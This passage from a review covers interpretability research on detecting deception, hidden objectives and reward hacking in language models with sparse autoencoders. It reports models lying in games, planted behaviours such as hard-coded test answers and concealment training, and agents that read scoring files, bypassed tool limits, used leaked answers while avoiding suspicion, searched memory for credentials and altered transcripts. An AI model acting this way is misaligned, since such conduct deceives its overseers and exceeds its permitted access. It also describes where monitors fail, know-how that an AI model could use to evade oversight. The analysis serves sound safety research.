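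This calculation assumes that examples of reasoning share no large direction apart from the cue. If they did, a latent could represent that direction as easily as the cue. The criteria for a genuine reasoning latent are very strict, because a latent can carry useful information about reasoning and still fail on text written specifically to cause errors. Running the same tests on latents with well-established meanings would show how many latents of any kind can pass. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, which their tests would not detect.

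The latents of one SAE in the study also failed, even though it had been fitted on chats and reasoning solutions rather than ordinary text. By contrast, *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted an SAE on a distilled model's reasoning steps and found directions that increased or reduced reflection and backtracking. But successful steering doesn't rule out a surface cue. Adding a direction for "wait" may make a model write the word, and the word may then lead the model to check its work.

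Steering can also damage a solution's formatting, not just its reasoning. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) fitted an SAE on another distilled model's reasoning and suppressed three of the SAE's most active latents. The model then wrote less of its mathematics in proper notation and boxed its final answer less often. They interpret this as evidence that reasoning and formatting share representations. But they selected the latents for their total activity, not for any specific link to reasoning, and very active latents may have many functions.

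### When good reasoning means a finished answer

RL produces many scored solutions, which could help researchers find latents for good reasoning without labeling examples by hand. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this with 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring solutions from RL runs. They ran the solutions through Llama 3.1 8B and fitted an SAE with 16,384 latents to its activations. The experiment therefore examines text produced during RL rather than changes that RL made to Llama.

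The researchers measured how well the two groups separate with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when examples are much closer to their own group than to the other and near 0 when the groups overlap. The score was 0.005 with all the latents. It rose to 0.79 after they selected the latents that best distinguished the groups and projected them onto a two-dimensional map. But they used the same examples to choose the latents and to compute the score, so a high score is unsurprising.

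Much of the separation reflected whether the solution was complete. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-scoring solutions and 69% of the low-scoring ones. A simple classifier that used only the words scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. Another that used only the length, the presence of a boxed answer and whether the reasoning section had ended scored 0.70, though this varied a lot between splits of the data.

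As a further control, Nagilla and colleagues applied a Llama Scope SAE fitted on ordinary text to the same solutions. It did not separate the groups, even when they selected the 50 latents that differed most between the groups. This is weak evidence against pretraining dictionaries in general, because a classifier trained on many latents might still have separated them. The control does show that the clean separation came from fitting and selecting latents on these solutions.

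The hybrids could also have recovered some of the gap by completing more of their answers. Their score counts correct final answers, so a direction that helps a base model finish its solution and state an answer would raise the score without improving the reasoning. The controls with random directions can't rule this out, because a random direction wouldn't help a model finish either. Comparing the hybrids with a base model steered only toward completing its answers would show how much of the recovery depends on the other reasoning steps.

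## Tests on models known to lie or to hide a behavior

Steering worked best where the misbehavior was easy to see in the model's answers. Deception is harder to detect, because a successful lie looks like an honest answer. To test dictionaries on deception, some researchers make a model lie and check which latents fire. Others plant a behavior in a model, train the model not to admit it, and ask an investigator to find the behavior without being told what it is.

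### Text about deception and deception by the model

Many dictionaries have latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal". These latents usually fire on passages about deception, such as a news report on fraud or the plot of a thriller. A monitor needs a latent that fires when the model itself writes something false to mislead someone. A latent for the topic of deception should fire when a model honestly summarizes a fraud trial, but it might not fire when a model falsely tells a customer that a product is in stock, because that lie may contain no words related to deception.

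Pretraining text has many passages about deception but few examples of a model deceiving anyone. When researchers collect activations from web pages, the model is processing other people's words, not making statements of its own. Some of those people were lying, and DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *The Secret Agenda* that about 0.16% of the Pile consists of emails from Enron, a company notorious for fraud. But a lie in a business email normally reads like any other statement, so a model can't identify it without the relevant facts.

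Fiction is probably a better source. A novel may reveal that the butler hid the knife and then have him tell the police he never saw it. To get his answer right, a model has to keep track of what he knows and predict that he will say the opposite. A base model could learn a feature for a lying speaker this way, and later training could apply it to the model's own answers, much as training on bad advice strengthened an existing persona in GPT-4o.

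The dictionary may still have no latent for that feature. Suppose words about deception appear once in 20,000 tokens of pretraining text, and a lie that a reader could recognize begins once in 2 million tokens. A dictionary with 100,000 working latents would then probably have latents for the words but not for the lies, according to the frequency rule that Templeton and colleagues found for single words. I made up both frequencies, but words about deception are surely much more common than recognizable lies.

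Models also lie for different reasons. A model can write something false because the user asked it to, because it is playing a character, or because the lie helps it reach a goal of its own. Most experiments use the first two kinds of lie, which are easier to produce on demand, but safety researchers worry most about the third.

### A game that rewards lying

DeLeeuw and colleagues adapted Secret Hitler, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who belongs to which party. The model receives the rules and a prewritten record of five rounds. The model plays the leader of the Fascists, who win if the other players elect it president. In the sixth round, two players demand to know its party, and it must write a speech. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the incoming president can pardon a liar.

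The researchers ran 2 to 30 trials on each of 38 models, and every model lied at least once. The rates varied, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials. All six models tested on a non-political version about snails and slugs also lied at least once. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", so the experiment shows that they will lie when a game calls for it, but not that they lie spontaneously.

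The researchers then examined lies with *Gemma Scope* SAEs, including one with about 16,000 latents and a version for the chat model. They found candidate latents by searching the labels for words such as "deception" and "manipulation". In most of the lies, the latents labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive. Only a latent for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. The deception latents were also inactive on selected transcripts from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stockbroker hid its use of inside information from its managers. The researchers don't report how many transcripts they ran through the SAEs or how often each latent fired, so the results are closer to observations than to a measured failure rate.

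They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying, using an SAE that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had fitted to layer 50 of the chat model. They adjusted more than 100 hand-picked latents, from full suppression to maximum strength. Suppressing any single deception latent did not make the model honest. Suppressing a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

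### Why the labeled latents might have stayed inactive

DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that automatically labeled latents fail to detect or control strategic deception. That seems right for the latents they tried, but it is much less clear that the dictionaries lack a latent for lying, because several different problems would produce the same result. The table lists four of these problems and a way to test for each.

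| Possible reason | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The labels are wrong or too narrow | Compare every latent's activity on lies and on honest answers, ignoring the labels |
| The information is at another layer | Repeat the comparison at every layer |
| The dictionary has no latent for lying | Train one probe on the activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction, and look for a gap |
| The model doesn't represent its move in the game as deception | Apply a probe trained on lies outside games |

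The first reason probably applies to at least some of these latents. A latent for misinformation in the news need not fire when a player says "I am a Liberal", so its inactivity may be correct. The last reason is easy to overlook. Bluffing is part of the game, and people who bluff at poker don't usually think of themselves as dishonest. If the model treats its speech as a legitimate move, latents for betrayal might stay inactive even in a dictionary that represents real deception perfectly.

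The secrecy latent has the opposite problem. It might fire for any player, honest or not, because the prompt is full of hidden roles and secret loyalties. A simple control would keep the transcript almost the same but assign the model the Liberal role, so that its statement "I am a Liberal" would be true. Any latent that fired equally in both versions would be responding to the game rather than to the lie. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that future work needs more control conditions.

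The steering result is limited evidence, because suppressing a latent that is already inactive during a lie can't change anything, whatever the latent represents. Turning the latent up is also uninformative in this game, because the model lies anyway. A better test is to turn latents up on prompts that the model would normally answer honestly. When the researchers tried this, maximizing a latent for people falling for tricks could make the model lie. This is some evidence that a latent related to deception can influence whether the model lies, even if the model doesn't need it to lie.

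Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie but left the model barely coherent. DeLeeuw and colleagues suggest that latents involved in lying may also be necessary for playing the game at all. Alternatively, the model may have been too damaged to write a proper speech, let alone a convincing lie. Measuring how often the damaged model can still state simple facts about the game would help distinguish these explanations.

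### Latents that change when a model follows orders to lie

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) ignored labels and compared all latents in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*. They gave models simple statements, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", and asked for a one-word answer, "True" or "False". One prompt told the model to be honest, a neutral prompt gave no such instruction, and a third told it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. On simple affirmative statements, accuracy fell from 97% with the neutral prompt to 10% with the deceptive one for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, and from 98% to 16% for Gemma 2 9B.

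For Llama, Long and colleagues used base-model SAEs from Llama Scope. For Gemma, they used the chat-model SAEs from the first *Gemma Scope*, which are also pretraining dictionaries. At each layer, they averaged the latents' activity just before the model's answer and compared the averages for different prompts.

The honest and neutral prompts gave nearly the same pattern in Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% overlap between the active latents. The deceptive prompt gave a very different pattern. Similarity and overlap fell sharply between layers 10 and 16, and the distance between the averages was largest at layer 16 of 32. The same shift appeared on a noisier set of claims on many subjects. Some latents changed almost completely, such as one at layer 16 that was active almost only under the honest prompt and one at layer 32 that was active under the deceptive prompt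 but not the honest one.

Pretraining dictionaries therefore have latents that respond strongly when someone tells a chat model to lie, but these latents may respond to the instruction rather than the lie. The deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so a latent for text about deception could fire on the instruction and stay active until the answer. The small difference between the honest and neutral prompts suggests that changes in wording don't always cause large shifts, but unlike "incorrectly", which reverses the answer the model must give, the word "honest" doesn't change the task.

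Two further comparisons could show whether the latents track lying or only the instruction to lie. Researchers could tell the model to write "False" for true statements as a harmless code, which reverses the answers without deceiving anyone. They could also look at the cases where the model disobeyed the instruction to lie. Llama judged 94% of negated statements correctly under the neutral prompt and 32% under the deceptive one, so it must often have told the truth when told to lie. In those cases, a latent that tracks the instruction should still be active, while one that tracks lying should not. Long and colleagues also did not steer the model with the latents, so we don't know whether any of them helps cause the false answers.

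### Probes that combine many latents

A classifier can combine all the latents, so no single latent has to represent deception. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared probes trained on the raw activations of Gemma 2 27B with probes trained on SAE latents from the same layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE was a *Gemma Scope* base-model dictionary with 131,072 latents. They trained the probes on 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four kinds of lie from another benchmark.

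The table shows two of the seven probe types. The ordinary probe is a linear classifier trained on the separate collection. The best-case probe is trained on half of each test set and scored on the other half. It uses activations from a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Kind of lie | Ordinary probe, activations | Ordinary probe, SAE latents | Best-case probe, activations | Best-case probe, SAE latents |
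|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a false identity, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gives an answer it believes is wrong to a question about hazardous science | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denies having hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The latents roughly matched the activations or did slightly worse. For the ordinary probe, this is weak evidence in the dictionary's favor, because most of the scores are close to guessing. The more informative best-case columns suggest that the dictionary keeps nearly all the information a linear classifier can use, and that the ordinary probe fails mainly because what it learns from one kind of lie doesn't carry over to another. On denials of hazardous knowledge, the ordinary probe scored well below 0.5, which means it tended to rate the lies as more honest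 than the truthful answers.

Moustafa and colleagues mention one exception in favor of SAEs. Some individual probes did better on latents in the last two rows, where the model is under pressure because the subject is dangerous. The score used above rose by at most 0.01, and only on wrong answers to hazardous questions. On denials of hazardous knowledge, one probe's recall (the share of lies it caught at a fixed threshold) rose from 20% to 36%, but its score for ranking lies above honest answers fell from 0.54 to 0.48. It probably caught more lies only because it called more answers lies.

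They also don't say whether Gemma 2 27B wrote the test answers in this comparison. If another model did, Gemma was only processing that model's lies, which might be harder to detect with a probe than Gemma's own.

The best-case scores also raise the question of how a probe can reach 0.92 when no latent stands for lying. Suppose that 100 latents are each slightly more active during lies, by 0.2 standard deviations. If their activity followed a bell curve, any one of them alone would score only 0.56. Adding k such latents together separates lies from honest answers by

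separation = 0.2√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

standard deviations, where r is the correlation between the latents' random variation. If they vary independently, r is 0 and 100 latents give a separation of 2, which corresponds to a score of 0.92. An investigator who read the labels of these latents would find 100 unremarkable concepts, none of which reliably indicates a lie.

The calculation also suggests why such probes can be fragile. With a correlation of only 0.05 between latents, the score for 100 latents falls to 0.72, and adding more cannot raise it above about 0.74. Many of the small differences may also come from the subject or style of the training examples, in which case they would disappear or even reverse on another kind of lie. Real latents are zero most of the time, so the bell curve is only a rough approximation, but the same reasoning applies to any large set of weak signals.

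DeLeeuw and colleagues report a similar success that needs the same caution. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that invited it to trade on inside information, then compared the responses that made the trade with those that refused. Maps of SAE activity showed the two groups in different regions, even without labels. However, the four latents they highlight as best at separating the groups concern quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, all of which naturally appear in a response that places an order. The SAE may have detected the order itself, which anyone reading the response could also see, and placing an order isn't the same as lying about it.

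### Looking for a hidden objective

All of these studies began with examples that researchers had already labeled as lies. In a blind audit, the investigators have no such examples.

In 2025, Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. The teams didn't know the objective or how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic first taught the model about errors in reward models, which score answers during RL in place of people, and then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that this training had never rewarded, which suggests that it had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

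Three of the four teams found the objective, using techniques that included SAEs, attempts to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The audit is good evidence that people with enough access can find a planted objective, and that an SAE can be part of a successful investigation. It doesn't show how much the SAE contributed, because the teams also used other techniques. One of these, searching the training data, is a very direct way to find something that researchers put there on purpose. To measure the value of a pretraining dictionary, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical teams with and without one.

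A comparison of only four teams would be weak evidence even if it were clean, and nobody can repeat the exercise with people who already know the answer. Anthropic therefore later gave the same challenge to AI agents. In one example, an agent used interpretability to hypothesize that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by checking the model's answers.

### Comparing auditing tools on 56 models

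AI agents can repeat an audit hundreds of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in copies of the chat version of Llama 3.3 70B. The behaviors include flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, invented citations, and cheating on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected results. The researchers planted each behavior in two ways and combined each way with two kinds of training not to confess, which gave 56 models.

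The first way was to train the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The second was to train it on 40,000 invented documents describing how evaluators observed the behavior in a fictional model called PRISM-4. When the researchers then told the tuned Llama that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as the documents described.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always converse with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the researchers counted a success if any of them described the planted behavior. They ran each combination of target model and tool 16 times. In the table, "generated prompts" means a helper model wrote varied inputs for the tool.

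| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

The SAE tool gave little benefit on any type of model, and all the tools that use the model's internal activity did worse than the top three in the table. Goodfire had fitted this SAE to the original Llama chat model, before the behaviors were planted. Sheshadri and colleagues don't state what text Goodfire used, so the SAE was not necessarily learned from pretraining text.

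The way they presented the latents may also have hidden useful information. They ran each target model on 50 general prompts and took the 50 most active latents at every token, which would give 500 entries for a ten-token prompt. A language model then removed labels about syntax and discarded tokens whose latents had no common theme. The agent received the rest, with no comparison to the original Llama. They could have ranked latents by how much their activity had increased, as Wang and colleagues did for GPT-4o, which would have required only another run of the original model. General prompts are also unlikely to trigger a behavior that depends on context, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers.

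The SAE's best result was on a model that had learned from documents to be skeptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behavior in 1 of 16 runs without the SAE and in 8 of 16 with it. The latents were related to AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent followed up with questions about policy. The dictionary therefore suggested the right hypothesis to an investigator that didn't know the answer. However, with each of three other tools, the agent found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to choose the settings for their tools, so the result may be better than it would be on a new model.

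A different failure occurred with the model that hard-codes test results. The SAE brought up a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the planted behavior. Yet the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never checked for hard-coded answers. Sheshadri and colleagues, who found the same problem with other tools, call it a "tool-to-agent gap", where a tool turns up relevant evidence but the agent doesn't reach the right conclusion. A stronger investigator might have used the latent better, so a low success rate doesn't show that the dictionary lacked the information. But a latent for a programming format is only a clue to the subject, and would be just as relevant to a model that solved such problems honestly.

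### Subjects are easier to find than behaviors

Comparing models trained on documents that describe a behavior with models trained on conversations that show it gives a rough test of the difference between text about a behavior and the behavior itself. A model trained on documents has processed thousands of descriptions of what it does. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that before any training against confession, these models admitted their behavior on about 51% of test prompts, compared with about 9% for models trained on conversations.

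The document-trained models were also easier to audit. With the weaker training against confession, the five tools that use internal activity raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, which also penalizes examples of confession, those tools did worse on average than only talking to the model, for both kinds of model. In both SAE examples above, the useful latents concerned the subject of the planted behavior, and neither example involved a latent for concealment or for the rule that the model was following.

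*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* helps explain why the subject is so easy to find. It covers 33 models with planted behaviors, including some with false beliefs, some trained on bad advice, and some that hide a secret word. The researchers ran random web text through each model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in activations over the first few tokens. They translated this average into related words and used it to steer the model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary", and steering made it write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

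An AI agent with this information identified at least the general subject or purpose of the tuning for 91% of the models, using at most five exchanges. The best agent limited to conversation did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges. The web text was unrelated to the tuning data, so the change must be present almost all the time. The researchers consider it a form of overfitting. Every tuning example concerned the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by keeping that subject slightly active everywhere.

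This makes planted behaviors unusually easy to detect with a dictionary. If a model always represents baking in its activations, an existing latent for baking may be more active on any text, and an auditor can find it without guessing which prompts reveal the behavior. Behavior that arises from ordinary training on many tasks need not leave such a trace. The same researchers found little or no trace of chat tuning with this method.

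For models with false beliefs, mixing in one pretraining document for every ten tuning documents substantially reduced the traces. With equal amounts, no agent averaged better than 2 on a five-point scale for identifying the tuning. Mixing may partly explain why the conversation-trained models in *AuditBench* were harder to audit, since half of their data was ordinary conversation. But those models also differ from the others in the format of their training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mixing.

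Mixing can weaken the behavior along with the trace, so it doesn't automatically produce a realistic test. In a small Llama model, the false beliefs became weaker when the traces disappeared. A dictionary may fail on such a model because it misses a hidden belief or because the belief is weaker. Researchers therefore need to measure how strong the planted behavior still is before they treat a failed audit as evidence against the dictionary.

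Models with planted behaviors can also have unintended flaws. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their early models sometimes finished an answer and then wrote the user's next message. This happened because about 11% of the examples used for the stronger training against confession mistakenly had a user's message as the target. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. If they had not noticed the problem, an auditor comparing those models with the original Llama could have found a large, real difference unrelated to the behavior under investigation.

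## Observation of agents and frontier models

When researchers audit a model for a planted behavior, they know the right answer and can count successes and failures. Developers also use dictionaries to study behavior that nobody planted, such as an agent looking for the answer key to its task. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic has published detailed cases in its system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models.

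### How agent transcripts differ from pretraining text

Agent transcripts contain text that is scarce in pretraining data. Special formatting separates the instructions, the model's messages and the tool calls. The tools return file listings, error messages and search results. The model also writes long reasoning in a style shaped by RL. The web has plenty of code and error messages, so tool outputs may be closer than the model's reasoning to the text a pretraining dictionary was trained on.

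Transcript length is a separate problem. In one study of agents that play a board game, a single transcript runs to about 50,000 tokens, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs on 64-token passages. A feature that depends on an instruction given 30,000 tokens earlier could not appear in such a short passage. Longer transcripts also make false alarms more likely. If a latent fires by mistake once in 100,000 tokens, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.5% in a 500-token conversation and about 39% in a 50,000-token transcript.

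Tests on web text can miss much of what later training changes. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) compares the activity of the same latents in an early snapshot from post-training (the stages after pretraining) and in the final model. Their activity hardly changed on documents like those used in pretraining but changed a great deal on ordinary chat questions, though mostly in latents for chat formatting.

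Anthropic also reports that the SAE's reconstruction error and sparsity remained stable across snapshots, but gives no figures. If most of a transcript is tool outputs, an average could hide poor reconstruction of the model's reasoning, so measuring each kind of text separately would be more useful.

### Signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Sonnet 4.5 and two later models, Anthropic trained SAEs on activations from snapshots taken during post-training. It reports the layer and snapshot used, but not the text used to produce the activations. That text could have been pretraining data, chat data or a mixture, so these cases cannot show whether pretraining text is enough.

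The Sonnet 4.5 investigation was about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The researchers ranked latents by how much their activity had grown during post-training on scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave. Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content, machine-generated text, and AI safety reached the top ten on some scenarios. On one set, the researchers measured activity only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the increase. However, these prompts closely resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, so the model may partly have learned to recognize a familiar kind of scenario.

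This supports using dictionaries as a search tool, since the ranking needed no labeled examples of evaluation awareness. But the researchers already knew that the model had begun to mention tests more often, and they had replaced the automatic labels of all four latents by hand. The same top-ten lists also included latents for word fragments and colons in structured data, which an investigator would have had to ignore.

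The researchers then subtracted directions related to evaluation awareness while the model responded to 100 scenarios. They used ten SAE latents, including the four above, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. Without steering, more than 80% of responses included a statement that the model was in a test, and none included misbehavior. Subtracting any of the 14 directions made these statements less frequent, and subtracting some of them also caused misbehavior, in at most 8 to 9% of scenarios. Subtracting ten random latents caused no misbehavior. This is good evidence that representations of testing affect behavior. However, the 8 to 9% is the maximum across both kinds of direction, so it may not have come from an SAE latent.

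Anthropic found no latents for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but warns that this doesn't rule out deception. The dictionary may have had no latent for the relevant kind of deception.

### Concealment in Claude Opus 4.5

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used an SAE with about 3 million latents, fitted to the middle layer of an early post-training snapshot. In one test, an early version of the model searched for news about interpretability research and received fake results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and gave the user a cheerful answer based on its existing knowledge.

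A latent for prompt injections fired on the fake results. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in material that a model reads, to hijack the model. Another latent, which represents ignoring such injections, fired before and during the answer. Latents for "holding back one's true thoughts" and for fake explanations were also active. Anthropic concludes that the model recognized the results as planted and represented its silence about them as a kind of concealment. The same pattern appeared in several RL transcripts, including one where the model ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

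The strongest examples for the prompt-injection latents were users' attempts to override the model's instructions, but in agent transcripts the latents also fired on tool calls and search results. A latent can therefore remain useful when its concept appears in a part of a transcript that its strongest examples did not include.

The researchers checked their interpretation of these latents by having the model analyze the transcript from an outside perspective, rather than by steering with the latents. In 12 of 30 samples, the model wrote that the answer could seem uncooperative or deceptive. This supports the interpretation, but a model that can recognize concealment in a transcript afterward may not have intended it at the time.

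A latent for fraud and deception also fired when a user asked the model to play a human character for harmless practice. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model regarded the role-play as deceptive or was only considering the possibility. In DeLeeuw and colleagues' game, latents with similar labels stayed inactive while models lied. A label such as "deception" can therefore mislead whether or not the latent fires.

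### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview during RL

By April 2026, Anthropic was using SAE latents from a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview to search large numbers of the model's RL transcripts. The researchers first used pairs of contrasting examples to find latents for reward hacking, deception, unsafe behavior, evaluation awareness and distress. They then flagged a transcript if the highest activation of any of these latents was in the top 1% of a reference set.

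This threshold flags unusual transcripts, whether or not anything is wrong. If researchers monitored 50 latents that varied independently, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. A Claude model therefore grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the monitored model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups.

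In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for information on how its work would be scored, and found it. A latent for strategic manipulation was active during the search. In another transcript, the model got around the limits of its browser tools by opening an application finder and running commands directly. Latents for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active. These behaviors were unplanned and occurred in actual training, so they are more realistic than planted ones. But they are selected examples, given without the rates of missed cases and false alarms needed to judge the monitor.

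One transcript from an earlier version of the model allows a comparison between an apparent accident and a cover-up. The model had been told not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. While fixing another problem, it ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. After the answer appeared, latents for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked number and widened its margin of error so that the result would not look suspicious, while latents for avoiding suspicion and for manipulation were active.

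The model also wrote that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a careful reader could have noticed the problem without an SAE. The latents were more informative in a different transcript, where a safety filter had blocked a dangerous setting in a script and the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Latents for evasion and secrecy fired as the model wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither. Another interpretability tool suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, so the latents seem to have tracked that the model was getting around a check, not whether it thought this was wrong.

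### When a latent both promotes and prevents an action

In another case, a user asked Mythos Preview to submit a signed code change, but the model lacked the necessary credentials. It searched for them and eventually tried to read them from the memory of a running program. A latent for unsafe or risky code was active on and off throughout.

Anthropic steered the model with this latent at the point where the search began. Subtracting its direction made the model attempt the task by ordinary means, as if the idea of searching memory had not come up. Adding the direction also reduced searching, but by making the model call the task unsafe and refuse. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount made bad behavior more likely, while adding more made it less likely.

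The researchers think such latents represent both an action and a negative judgment of it, so that at low strength the latent brings the action to mind, and at high strength the negative judgment leads to refusal. They cite as support that the ten emotion directions closest to this latent were all negative, although even the top three had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.13.

This makes it harder to identify causes by steering. The simple formula for a latent's contribution relies on the assumption that behavior changes in proportion to the latent's strength. Here, the direction of the effect changes with strength, so a researcher who tests only one setting could conclude that the latent prevents an action it normally helps cause. A monitor also can't determine from a latent's activity alone whether the latent is making the model more or less likely to act.

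### What post-training added to Mythos Preview

Anthropic also asked whether post-training had created these behaviors. The researchers cut transcripts just before a bad action and had both the base model and the final model continue them. Compared with the base model, the final model showed the largest increases in cheating on tasks and taking unrequested actions, and modest decreases in concealment and destructive actions. The base model could therefore already produce many of the behaviors, but it was continuing transcripts that a post-trained model had begun, which may have led it toward the same actions.

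Anthropic's researchers had difficulty tracing the changes to particular latents. The effect of steering with a latent often changed during post-training, as fine-tuning changed the effect of Ward and colleagues' backtracking direction. Anthropic's researchers also found no clear correlation between a latent's effect and its change in activity. Vetter and colleagues had the same difficulty with emergent misalignment in open models. Sometimes searching the training data for key phrases or commands was more informative, because it found examples in which the behavior was rewarded.

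### Reading an agent's text with another model's dictionary

Researchers can also apply a dictionary without access to the agent's activations, by running its transcripts through a different model. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) does this for Diplomacy, a game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often betray each other. The researchers used RL to train an agent based on Qwen3-235B. They then ran its transcripts through Gemma 3 27B in windows of 1,024 tokens and applied a 262,000-latent Gemma Scope 2 SAE made for the chat version of Gemma.

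Researchers looked for latents whose activity on an agent's own text rose or fell during training, and had a language model turn these trends into hypotheses about the agent's behavior. They also grouped related latents and, for comparison, generated hypotheses from ordinary summaries of the transcripts. To test a hypothesis, they asked a language model which of two short excerpts came from later in training, both with and without showing it the hypothesis. They then asked three developers of the game environment which hypotheses seemed worth exploring.

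| Source of hypotheses | Hypotheses that passed the test | Average rating by developers, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of latents | 26 of 29 | 0.85 |
| Single latents | 9 of 20 | 0.63 |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 | 0.90 |

The test suited the latents because the excerpts were short and one excerpt in each pair came from text where the relevant latent had fired, while the summaries often described strategies that unfold over much longer passages. In another test, with human volunteers, 7 of 12 groups of latents improved accuracy. One group, about negotiating in foreign languages, lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, partly because some excerpt pairs contained no such negotiation.

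The method found a reward hack. The agent received a small reward for each message, and late in training it sent many duplicates. A second latent showed that it also began writing duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues confirmed both trends by searching the text for key phrases. In another comparison, a latent for using the tool that ends a phase of the game distinguished a successful training run from a failed one three steps before their rewards diverged.

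However, Gemma has access only to what the agent wrote. If s is the agent's internal state, t is its text and z is the set of Gemma latents, then z depends on t alone. A basic result in information theory gives

information about s in z ≤ information about s in t

If two agents produce identical transcripts that include "I will support your attack on Vienna", Gemma's latents will be identical for both, even if one agent is sincere and the other plans to betray its ally. The dictionary can reveal the lie if the agent has written its plan elsewhere in the same window, but not if the plan exists only in the agent's activations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model's internals largely untested. Their results show that a dictionary can help people search long transcripts, but detecting hidden intentions is a different task.

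### A direction for reward hacking

A monitor that reads only text also fails if the agent edits its transcript. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how to cheat on an evaluation. Some tried to alter their transcripts to hide what they had done.

Goodfire studied three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three agent benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, 50 to 96% of runs involved reward hacking. This includes copying a solution from memory and reasoning about hidden tests, as well as sabotage and theft.

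To find an internal signal, the researchers used the method that gave the refusal direction, taking the difference between average activations on simple, artificial coding examples. Goodfire reports that probes for this kind of signal detected hacks that a language model missed when it read the agent's reasoning, and that the probes worked well beyond their training data.

This direction responds both to an agent's own cheating and to ordinary writing about cheating. Among passages of internet text, it responded strongly to one about computer makers who design processors to do well on speed tests, and to one about a program that cheated by hiding information in images. If the base model represents cheating in the same way, a large enough dictionary fitted on web text could have a latent for it.

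The probes' success doesn't show whether a pretraining dictionary contains a latent that detects the same hacks. To test this, researchers could find the latent closest to Goodfire's direction and measure how well it detects them.

### Explanations in words

A natural-language autoencoder replaces the dictionary with written text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. The first writes a short explanation of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error, as it does for an SAE, but the information has to pass through words instead of a few active latents. Both models start as copies of the model under study, and the researchers first train them on summaries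 of text so that the explanations begin as readable English. The finished autoencoders explained 60 to 80% of the variance.

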